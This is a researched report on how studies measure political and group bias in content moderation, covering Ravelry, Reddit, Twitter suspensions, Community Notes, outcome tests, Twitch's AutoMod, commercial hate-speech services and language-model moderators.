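### Ravelry's debate group

Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other textile crafters, had a group called Big Issues Debate, where members argued about politics and religion. When a post there broke a rule, moderators usually left it up, crossed out the offending words and gave a reason. This let Shen, Yoder and colleagues read the text that moderators objected to and be sure that a moderator, not the author, had acted. For *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (2018), they collected 350,376 posts by 3,320 users, written between 2007 and 2017.

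Members could tag each other's posts "agree" or "disagree". Shen and colleagues classed a user as holding minority views if "disagree" tags outnumbered "agree" tags in most of the threads the user joined. Because the group was mainly liberal, the users with minority views were mainly conservative. On a sample of 40 posts, the tags closely matched two annotators' judgements of whether each post's opinion was liberal or conservative.

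The researchers also had to allow for the possibility that conservatives behaved worse. They used a statistical model to sort sentences into ten types according to their role in the conversation, such as making a claim or correcting somebody. A list of offensive words would not have worked, because the group tolerated profanity and its members quoted slurs when debating them. Personal opinions, emotional outbursts and challenges to other people's views were noticeably more common in moderated posts. Each post received a risk score based on the strongest of these three types.

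Holding minority views multiplied the odds of moderation by 5.7, after controlling for this risk score and the user's recent moderation history. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied them by only 1.6. Yet Shen and colleagues call the effect of viewpoint negligible because its Cohen's d was 0.13. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups by the typical variation within them, and even large relative differences look small when the event is rare. For example, if moderators crossed out text in 0.25% of majority posts and 1.4% of minority posts, the odds ratio would be 5.7 and Cohen's d about 0.13. Most conservative posts would be untouched, but a conservative who posted every day would have text crossed out in about five posts a year, compared with about one for a daily poster in the majority.

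This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the YouTube study found, but it does not show that the moderators were prejudiced. They judged posts that other members had flagged, and conservatives had far more opponents who might flag their posts. Unequal review can produce unequal sanctions even if reviewers are fair, as on the invented platform in the previous section. This would also fit the complaints that Shen and colleagues quote. Most moderated users accepted that they had broken a rule but said others got away with the same behaviour.

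The measures of viewpoint and behaviour are also imperfect, because each may partly reflect the other. Rude posts may attract "disagree" tags whatever their politics, so some people counted as holding minority views may only have been rude. Shen and colleagues built the risk score from the kinds of sentence that moderators had punished most. If moderators disliked a style of argument because conservatives used it, the score would treat that dislike as a legitimate reason for punishment.

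### Reddit's volunteer moderators

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) studied a much larger system of volunteer moderation. They examined more than a hundred independent Reddit communities devoted to particular places, according to an interview with Huang in Godfrey's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (2024). Their dataset contained removed comments from 1.2 million users, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in mesazona's *New Analysis* (2024). They estimated people's politics from their language and networks, and found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own.

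Reddit's archives make it easier to know who removed a comment. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), a separate study of enforcement on the site, identifies moderators' removals by the word "removed", which replaces the comment's text. It found that comment removals made up about 80% of actions in a set of public moderation logs from 2018. The archives do not reliably show when moderators removed whole posts, so studies based on them miss part of what moderators do.

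Unlike the YouTube audit, this study compared removals with each moderator's own politics. This matters because if conservatives were ruder everywhere, both liberal and conservative moderators would remove more of their comments, which could not by itself explain why moderators on each side remove more from the other. Huang told Godfrey that biased moderation was "not limited to any one side". However, people may be ruder when they visit a community that disagrees with them, which could also explain the pattern. Neither the abstract nor the interview describes how the main comparison allowed for this. They also don't give the size of the bias, so we can't tell whether it was larger or smaller than Ravelry's.

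The abstract does describe matching for another question, how users reacted to removals. Users whose comments moderators had removed later said less about politics in the same community than similar users did. Later moderation records will therefore contain fewer of these users' political comments. In a simulation, biased removals also made communities more politically uniform.

Experiments can hold the comments constant. In research described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, participants decided which comments to delete from political discussions. Those who identified very strongly with a cause deleted almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those closer to their views. Participants who identified weakly deleted about 20% of each kind. The results suggest that political bias depends more on how strongly people identify with an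 opinion than on whether they hold it. People who volunteer to run a political forum may well be more committed than average.

### Companies and volunteers

Companies and volunteers also work under different constraints. *The Federalists of the Internet*, a law review article, compares central moderation to a strong national government, with one set of policymakers and consistent rules. Reddit is closer to a federation, in which local moderators decide for themselves what belongs. This lets a community for socialists or gun owners protect its character, but it also gives moderators more room to act on their politics. Huang said in the interview that platforms have practically no guidelines or oversight for how users moderate the spaces they control.

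Moderators' familiarity with users may also matter. Shen and colleagues suggest that moderators on Ravelry recognised the conservatives in their group and judged them as members of a political side. A company reviewer working through a long queue usually knows much less about who wrote a comment, and so has less opportunity to favour political allies. Company systems can still be biased through their policies, their software or the reports they receive.

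YouTube has both kinds of moderation, since channel owners control their own comment sections. The YouTube and Reddit findings may therefore not conflict. Suppose 80% of the comments on every channel come from the owner's side, and owners delete 2% of those and 5% of comments from opponents. Left-leaning and right-leaning videos would both lose 2.6% of their comments. The YouTube audit would show no difference, even though every channel owner was biased. To detect this bias, a researcher would need to compare the commenter's politics with the owner's, as Huang and colleagues did with Reddit's moderators.

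A model trained on one subreddit's removals could learn the moderators' political biases along with the subreddit's rules. Training on many subreddits would cancel some opposing biases, but probably not all. *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that the average user in the Reddit study scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). If most moderators lean left and remove more of the comments they disagree with, a model trained on many subreddits could give conservative comments higher risk scores even in communities that welcome them.

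### Later studies of removals

Enforcement can also change suddenly, so an audit from a quiet period may not describe what a platform does in a crisis. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts by US news sources around the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, weighting each post by how many people had engaged with it. Before the attack, the posts that disappeared had roughly the same political mix as those that stayed up. Around 6 January, removals fell disproportionately on slightly right-wing and far-right pages. However, the comparison did not match posts on their content, and these pages may have published more rule-breaking material about the riot.

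Ruiz and colleagues found that 42.6% of all the German TikTok posts about the federal election mentioned the far-right party AfD in their descriptions, compared with 49.8% of those that later disappeared. In a smaller collection from the 2024 Saxony state election, the figures were 56.3% and 70.2%. These percentages do not show bias against the AfD, because a post that mentions the party may be attacking it, and most of the missing federal posts seem to have been withdrawn by their creators.

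The study's main advance is a way to distinguish users' withdrawals of their own posts from the platform's enforcement. TikTok returns codes that indicate why a post is missing, and Ruiz and colleagues used them to estimate that the platform had removed or restricted 13% of the federal election posts. The method may wrongly count a post as a withdrawal if it vanished when TikTok banned its author. But a researcher could use the same codes to compare enforcement alone across parties, which Jiang and colleagues could not do on YouTube.

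None of these studies checked whether the removed posts had broken a rule. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) did so on a small scale, to find out whether moderators treated anonymous throwaway accounts worse than ordinary ones. One researcher compared 48 removed posts and comments with the rules of Reddit and of each community, and concluded that moderators and bots had been right to remove all of them. Two assistants agreed. Even if the 48 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a wrongful removal rate of up to about 6%, and the researcher knew that each item had been removed, which may have influenced the judgments. The check also covered only removed items. Even if every removal was justified, moderators could have left up rule-breaking posts from ordinary users while removing similar ones from throwaway accounts. Detecting that would require a review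 of the posts they left up.

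## Twitter suspensions after the 2020 US election

Mosleh and four colleagues compared Twitter's suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters, whom they identified by their hashtags (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). They randomly chose 4,500 users of #Trump2020 and 4,500 users of #VoteBidenHarris2020 from 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (roughly 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (roughly 200), a gap too large for chance to explain.

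The researchers also measured how often each user had shared links to untrustworthy news sites in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake-news sites. By their ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

Many conservatives would not accept fact-checkers as judges. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans, and far more Republicans than Democrats, thought fact-checkers were biased. Mosleh and his colleagues therefore also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to rate the sites, and again found a fourfold difference. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* adds that the Trump group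 shared far more low-quality links even when only Republicans' ratings counted. The balanced panel of 970 people gave fairly high marks to both the conservative New York Post and The New York Times. The sites they trusted least included Before It's News and Real News Right Now.

### What follows from the gap

Twitter's suspensions clearly violated demographic parity, but a neutral policy could have produced the same figures. Suppose Twitter suspended 30% of users who often shared low-quality links and 2% of everyone else, whatever their politics. If 63% of the Trump group and 9% of the Biden group were frequent sharers, Twitter would suspend 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

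A biased policy could also have produced the overall suspension rates of 19.6% for the Trump group and 4.5% for the Biden group. Suppose instead that 48% of the Trump group and 12% of the Biden group were frequent sharers, and that Twitter suspended 35% of the frequent sharers who supported Trump but only 20% of those who supported Biden. Suppose it also suspended 5.4% of the remaining Trump supporters and 2.4% of the remaining Biden supporters. The overall rates would be the same, although Trump supporters would be roughly twice as likely to be suspended for the same behaviour.

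The gap alone therefore doesn't show bias, and Mosleh acknowledges that the study does not rule it out. His co-author David Rand says that if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them, that would not have shown bias either. In an MIT Sloan article, Rand goes further and says that we should expect the asymmetry if fact-checking is working properly. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether Twitter's enforcement was neutral. The similarity between the two ratios, about 4 for links and 4.4 for suspensions, doesn't tell us this either, because suspensions don't necessarily rise in proportion to links.

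To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare Trump and Biden supporters who behaved alike. This is hard when politics and behaviour are closely related, because few users on one side behave like typical users on the other. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart from the study whose caption calls political orientation "not a unique predictor" of suspension. This means that other traits also predicted suspension, which leaves open whether politics had an effect of its own.

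### A contested rule and many causes

Critics can accept all of the study's numbers and still object to the rule. Letting Republicans rate the sites helps to answer who decides what is untrustworthy, but it doesn't settle whether Twitter should have punished people for sharing untrustworthy material. A platform can apply its rules consistently and still disadvantage conservatives if it punishes a fault that is more common on the right and tolerates a comparable one that is more common on the left.

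A policy can affect one political side more than the other without mentioning politics. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collected 14 scholars' views after the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating whether platforms penalise users for their opinions. One scholar, David Broniatowski, reported that Facebook's misinformation policies led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Vaccine-sceptical content was more likely to lean right, so the policies probably affected the right more. Facebook also appeared to have removed some pro-vaccine content, and Broniatowski attributed the results to flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

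Rating whole sites is also a crude way to measure misinformation, because an unreliable site sometimes publishes a true story, and people sometimes link to a false one to mock it. The timing also matters. Reason points out that Trump's supporters were naturally more likely to spread claims of a stolen election in 2020, and argues that Democrats were more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Mosleh and his colleagues found that conservatives shared more low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, so the difference in sharing is unlikely to be peculiar to one election. But the main comparison of suspensions covers only a single, unusual period.

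We also don't know why Twitter suspended the accounts. For the first half of 2021, Twitter (2022) reported permanently suspending 453,754 accounts for child sexual exploitation and 44,974 for promoting terrorism or violent organisations. These are worldwide totals and probably include few of the accounts in the study, but they show that we can't infer the offence from a suspension alone. Twitter often applied a milder sanction to misleading claims about the election. It put warning labels on about 300,000 tweets between 27 October and 11 November 2020.

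One cause of suspension had an obvious political slant. After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts that promoted QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021) reports that in many cases one person ran a large number of them. The suspensions fell within the nine months that Mosleh and his colleagues studied. If their sample included many of these accounts, the gap partly reflects one decision about one movement, and fewer people than accounts were affected. Twitter justified the suspensions by citing the risk of violence. A critic could reasonably ask whether it would have acted as harshly against a comparable movement on the left, and the study includes no such case for comparison.

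Right-leaning content was already more common among suspended accounts before the purge, so the purge cannot be the whole explanation. For *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension*, Chowdhury, Saha and colleagues (2021) collected 240 million tweets about the election, posted by 21 million users. On 1 January 2021, they checked which of these users Twitter had suspended. They found 355,573 suspended users and compared them with a similar number of other users.

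| Average per user | Suspended | Not suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.78% | 0.43% |
| Offensive tweets | 6.45% | 5.21% |
| Tweets with spam keywords | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| Tweets with conspiracy hashtags or links to listed propaganda sites | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Right-leaning tweets | 7.25% | 6.00% |
| Left-leaning tweets | 3.97% | 5.65% |
| Age of account in days | 964 | 1,973 |
| Tweets per day | 33.5 | 20.8 |

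Suspended users did worse on every measure of rule-breaking, as we would expect if Twitter was enforcing its rules. But most of these differences are small compared with the variation between users. Account age shows by far the largest difference relative to that variation. New accounts that tweet constantly are typical of spammers, so Twitter may have suspended many of the suspended users for spamming, whatever their politics. Chowdhury and colleagues did not match users on behaviour, and they acknowledge that they could not determine why Twitter suspended any particular person.

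A model trained on the suspensions that Mosleh and his colleagues recorded would predict more than four times the risk of suspension for accounts that used a Trump hashtag, even if spam and the QAnon purge explain much of the difference.

### A reply from Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets users judge posts through Community Notes. Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To apply this "bridging" rule, an algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to estimate where they stand relative to one another.

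Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used these notes to answer the objection that liberal fact-checkers had defined misinformation. They examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts that person followed. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Two other ways of inferring politics gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

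Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans had simply posted 2.3 times as much, which would have explained the count. In a random sample of 474,394 English tweets containing the word "the", they found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans. But volunteers can only annotate posts they see, and the sample gives a tweet that ten people saw the same weight as one that reached millions. In Jackson's collection, Andrew Guess describes an experiment on Twitter in which the ranking algorithm boosted centre-right politicians more than centre-left ones in most of the countries studied. If Republican posts reached more people on X, they would attract more notes even if they were no more misleading.

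Volunteers also choose which posts to check. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), they tend to write notes on political opponents' posts, and they annotate Republicans more often. X also lets users request notes, and these requests disproportionately concern Democrats' posts. *Request a Note* (2025) found that, among posts with requests, those by Republicans were more likely to get a note. The Republican posts may have been more misleading, or the volunteers may have been more interested in correcting Republicans. Bridging cannot show which explanation is right because it only filters notes that have already been written. As *Community Notes* (2025) points out, it does not correct bias by omission.

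Renault and colleagues reply that if biased volunteers had caused the imbalance, bridging should have reduced it. Instead it grew, as Republicans' posts drew 60% of proposed notes but 70% of helpful ones. Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' because volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on them, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to succeed (10.41% against 6.78%). Even if volunteer bias explains the entire difference in proposed notes, correcting for it would still leave Republicans with about 1.5 times as many helpful notes, provided that extra notes on Democrats' posts succeeded at the same rate as the existing ones.

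The raters could still lean left as a group, since the algorithm balances Community Notes participants, not the US electorate. However, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning biased source reduced a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.8%, compared with 1.5% for an equally biased right-leaning source. This would be surprising if raters simply favoured the left, although it concerns the sources cited in notes, not the posts under review.

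The Community Notes study therefore substantially supports the claim that Republicans on X shared more misleading posts, by a standard that doesn't depend on fact-checkers' verdicts. The exact ratio is much less certain. The study doesn't show why Twitter suspended accounts two years earlier, under different owners and policies.

### Were the sanctioned users guilty?

The economist Gary Becker proposed an alternative to comparing sanction rates, which is to check how often the decisions turned out to be right. If a platform demands less evidence against one group, it should punish more innocent people in that group, and a smaller share of those it sanctions should turn out to be guilty. In the notation used earlier, this outcome test compares

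P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) with P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

where Ŷ = 1 now means that the platform sanctioned the account. A lower value for group a suggests bias against a. Equalised odds works in the other direction, starting from guilt or innocence.

The success rates of proposed notes amount to an outcome test of the volunteers, though a seriously flawed one. Notes on Democrats' posts failed more often, which suggests that volunteers needed less evidence to challenge a Democrat than a Republican. This would be surprising if the volunteers were biased against Republicans.

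Suppose a platform sanctions every account that is at least 50% likely to be breaking the rules. In group A, every account above that threshold has a 60% chance of breaking them, and in group B, every such account has a 90% chance. The platform applies the same threshold to both groups, but 60% of the accounts it sanctions in A are breaking the rules, compared with 90% in B. The outcome test would wrongly indicate bias against A.

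The test can even indicate bias against the wrong group. Suppose each group also has as many accounts at 40% risk as it has above the threshold, and the platform lowers the threshold to 30% for B alone. It now sanctions B's 40%-risk accounts but not A's. Of the accounts it sanctions, 65% are guilty in B and 60% in A. The test therefore still indicates bias against A, although the platform is harsher on B.

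This is the problem of infra-marginality. Only accounts close to the threshold show where it lies, but the average also includes those far above it. Republicans' posts might similarly include more claims that almost everyone agrees are false. Notes on Republicans' posts would then succeed more often even if volunteers were quicker to challenge Republicans in doubtful cases.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found what appears to be a real example in police searches. They analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. Their "threshold test" uses search rates and success rates to jointly estimate how risk is distributed among the drivers of each race and how high the risk must be before officers search.

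| Drivers stopped | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, all departments | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black, all departments | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| White, Raleigh | 2% | 13% | 9% |
| Black, Raleigh | 4% | 16% | 6% |

In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test finds the opposite. A likely reason is that officers stopped more Black drivers who had contraband in plain view, and these easy cases raised the success rate. Simoiu and colleagues say they cannot be certain which test is right. Many combinations of risks and thresholds would fit the figures for a single department, so the threshold test must assume that departments resemble one another in certain ways. To use it, a platform would need comparable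 units, such as many moderation teams, and reliable information about who was guilty.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest the simpler precaution of concluding that a group faces bias only if its members are sanctioned more often and those sanctioned are less often guilty. They proved that this test gives the right answer if the probability of belonging to the group either only rises or only falls as risk increases. When they applied it to 2.8 million police stops in California, 33 of the 56 agencies appeared to discriminate against Black people in searches, and most of the other results were inconclusive. The assumption can fail when it is much easier to tell guilty from innocent in one group, as it might be for a moderator who reads one language better than another.

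On the invented platform described earlier, this combined test correctly detects bias against B, because moderators sanctioned more people in B and a smaller share of those sanctioned were guilty. But if moderators had made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, 83% of the sanctioned users in each would have been guilty, and the test would have detected no bias. Innocent people in B would still have been twice as likely to be sanctioned, because moderators reviewed twice as many of them. Outcome tests can therefore miss unfairness in the choice of whom to review.

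For Community Notes, the combined test is inconclusive, because volunteers challenged Republicans more often and those challenges were more often right. Twitter suspended Trump supporters more often than Biden supporters, but the test can't be applied there because nobody outside the company knows which side's suspended users were more likely to have broken a rule. Careful reviewers could find out from a random sample of suspended accounts on each side, if they had the original posts and the stated reasons for suspension. If the suspended Trump supporters had broken a rule less often, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than the gap in suspensions.

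### Removals that users reported

Researchers without such access can ask users what content or accounts they lost. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) surveyed 909 Americans in late 2020 about removals in the previous year that they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% reported losing content, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% did, compared with 25% of moderates. Conservatives were also more likely than moderates to report losing an account (21% against 10%), and Black participants more likely than white participants (16% against 10%).

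In a second survey, 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black described content of theirs that platforms had removed. Two of the researchers compared these descriptions with the platforms' rules and judged that 14 of 70 conservatives and 2 of 66 transgender participants had lost clearly false content. Fourteen transgender participants and 2 conservatives had lost material removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the rules. One participant said a platform had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. Black participants more often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice.

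We can read this as a rough outcome test. Transgender participants lost content more often than conservatives did and seem to have broken the rules less often, so both halves of the combined test point to bias against them. Conservatives lost content more often than moderates, but the second survey left out moderates who were neither transgender nor Black, so we can't tell from it whether conservatives' removals were more or less justified than those of moderates in general. Haimson and colleagues conclude that in conservatives' cases moderation seemed to be "actually working as it should". That goes too far, because platforms could remove many clear violations by conservatives and still be too strict with them in doubtful cases.

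Relying on self-reports adds other problems. The researchers never saw the removed posts, and people may describe their own posts generously. Asking only about removals that people disagreed with can also make two groups look different when moderators treated them the same. Suppose each group has ten justified removals and five mistaken ones, and both groups object to all the mistaken ones. If one group also objects to all ten justified removals and the other to only five, mistakes will make up a third of the first group's complaints and half of the second's. The sample was also not representative, and only 19% of the people who described lost content had lost it on Twitter.

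The researchers' judgements about which posts broke the rules are open to dispute. The researchers disclosed that they were all politically liberal, and they tried to reduce bias by considering the answers separately from participants' politics. They treated a conservative's statement of hatred for LGBT people as a clear violation, but placed posts such as "Men are trash" in a grey area, reasoning that criticism of a dominant group does less harm. A critic who thinks hate speech rules should protect everyone equally would count more of the transgender participants' removals as justified. Hiding the author's identity from reviewers would guard against favouritism, but would make it harder to tell when someone is using a slur about their own group.

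## Twitch's automatic filter and commercial moderation services: controlled tests

In a controlled audit, researchers choose messages, send them to the moderation system and record each decision. They can then see how the system treats the same message about different groups, which records of past removals don't show. The strictest version is a paired test, in which two messages differ in a single feature, such as the group they name. If a filter blocks "Being gay is great" and allows "Being straight is great", the swapped word must be the reason. Jiang and colleagues matched YouTube comments on 14 traits, but any trait they had not recorded could have distorted the result. A paired test avoids this problem because the rest of the message stays the same.

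The method comes from research on job discrimination. Researchers send employers pairs of applications with equivalent qualifications but names that suggest, for example, different races, and compare how many replies each set receives. These pairs can't match exactly, because an employer who received two identical applications would become suspicious. With software, researchers can send thousands of pairs that are identical except for the swapped term. The test still works only if the system judges each message separately and the swap doesn't change the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

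### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds back suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. It has four separate filters for hatred, which cover disability; women; sexuality and gender; and race, ethnicity and religion. Each has five settings, from no filtering to maximum.

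Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod on channels that only they could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notice of each message it held, with the reason. Some messages, mostly ones containing slurs, neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice. The researchers inferred that Twitch had blocked them with a word list before they reached AutoMod. They sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025, and had to open 30 accounts because Twitch kept banning their bots. The order of the messages made no difference, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they arrived alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones.

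The messages came from four research datasets whose texts were already labeled. The table gives the results with all four filters set to maximum.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Other messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements written by a language model | 7% | 2% |
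| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, Twitch blocked the same share of hateful messages as harmless ones, so a block was no evidence that a message was hateful. The 9% for SBIC is harder to interpret because "other" there includes every post that the annotators did not unanimously call offensive. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, raising AutoMod from its weakest active setting to its strongest increased the share of hateful tweets it caught only from 5.3% to 6.4%.

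Most of the hate that passed the filter was implicit, relying on stereotypes or insinuation. To test how much slurs mattered, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful posts that had passed and changed only each group's name, replacing it with a slur. Twitch then blocked all 110.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had the language model GPT-4o write positive or educational sentences around them, such as one saying that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum. Because the test used only 20 phrases, all chosen for being sensitive, it doesn't measure how often AutoMod blocks supportive messages in general. It does show that AutoMod can block messages that Twitch's own policy allows.

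The differences between groups are less clear. The next table shows how much hate Twitch caught with only the relevant filter on.

| Subject of the hate | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Women | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

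Disabled people got the most protection on DynaHate, but appear to get the least in the combined column. The published counts and rates imply that more than three quarters of the messages about disability, but only about a third of those about women, came from ToxiGen, where Twitch caught almost nothing. The best-protected group is different in each dataset. The audit is therefore strong evidence that Twitch's filters protected every group poorly, but weak evidence about which group fared worst.

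The word list affected groups differently. It accounted for 55% of the hate about sexuality and gender that Twitch caught, but only 1.5% of the hate about women. When the researchers turned off the filter for race and religion, the list accounted for 37% of the blocks on hate against Black people, compared with 6% for Jewish people and 9% for Muslims. They attribute this to the n-word, by far the most common term in the messages the list blocked. Such a list protects Black users more from explicit abuse, but it also blocks their messages when they use the word among themselves.

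### Five commercial services

Websites without a filter of their own can send each comment to a commercial service, which scores how hateful it is. The site chooses the cut-off and what to do with comments that score above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services between March and August 2024, with about five million queries based on four datasets. The table shows two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit hate, and SBIC, which has more implied stereotypes.

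| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

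All five services missed more hate on SBIC. Perspective API, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw, did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw also published that dataset, so the service may have learned from similar text. It missed 75% of hateful statements on ToxiGen. Google's own service instead flagged too much, marking 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

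A different cut-off would change all these error rates, so Hartmann and colleagues also measured how well each service ranked messages. Their measure, a version of the AUC, is roughly the chance that a hateful message gets a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. On Civil Comments, Google's service scored 73% for messages about Latino people and 45% for those about disabled people. The other four all had their two lowest scores for messages about Black and LGBTQ people:

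- Amazon: 86% and 85%
- Microsoft: 58% and 60%
- OpenAI: 73% and 72%
- Perspective: 87% and 86%

On HateXplain, another dataset, the Amazon and OpenAI moderation services did best on messages about LGBTQ people. As with Twitch's filter, how the groups rank depends on the test messages.

Messages about different groups also differ in other ways, so Hartmann and colleagues ran a paired test. They chose 34 words for minority or disadvantaged groups and replaced each with a counterpart, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". This gave 25,738 pairs of short invented sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. For each pair they calculated:

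difference = score with the dominant group's word − score with the other group's word

A negative difference means that the service scores the sentence as more hateful when it names the disadvantaged group. For example, "Being Muslim is fun" had an average score of 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" had 0.36, a difference of −0.06. Words for LGBTQ people raised scores the most overall, and did so on every service in every sample, probably because such words are common in hateful training examples. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Words for Muslims and Jews also raised scores strongly on Amazon's service, but only in harmless sentences. Words for Latino people often lowered the score. Overall, swapping the groups changed scores least on OpenAI's service. A higher score affects moderation only when it pushes a message over the site's cut-off.

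Google's service had done badly on messages about Muslims, but in the paired test, swapping in words for Muslims did not raise its scores much, so something else in those messages may have caused the errors.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged messages and 1,086 missed ones. Counter-speech, which quotes or condemns someone else's hate, made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrongful flags, and reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10%. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27% of Microsoft's. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure what proportion of counter-speech a service would flag. Implicit hate made up between 19% and 28% of the missed messages.

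Some of the services' apparent mistakes are errors in the datasets' labels. Depending on the service, the readers judged that 2% to 13% of the messages counted as wrongly flagged were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of those counted as missed were not. They were unsure about many more.

### Language models as moderators

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective API is being withdrawn and that platforms are turning to language models instead. A platform can give these models its rules in ordinary language. When Shukla and colleagues gave language models Twitch's guidelines, the models detected hate better than AutoMod did. But a model that is accurate overall may still perform differently across groups.

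In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models in September 2026 with 421 sentence templates, each in seven versions that named different groups. All four models averaged at least 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless messages. For each hateful template, the researchers calculated a group's excess as 1 if the model missed that group's version, or 0 if it didn't, minus the share of the other six versions it missed. If a model missed only the version about women and one other, women's excess was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Over all 325 hateful templates, women's excess averaged 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear gap.

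The models also had to explain their decisions. When they missed hate against women, they often described it as personal dislike of an individual, although they had called the same sentence about another group hate speech. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Swapping the group can also change how a sentence reads. "That woman" is an everyday way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a reader could reasonably see more group hatred in the second. This can't explain every case, since some of the missed statements were about women in general.

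Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) likewise found on four datasets that explicit criteria did not reliably improve classification.

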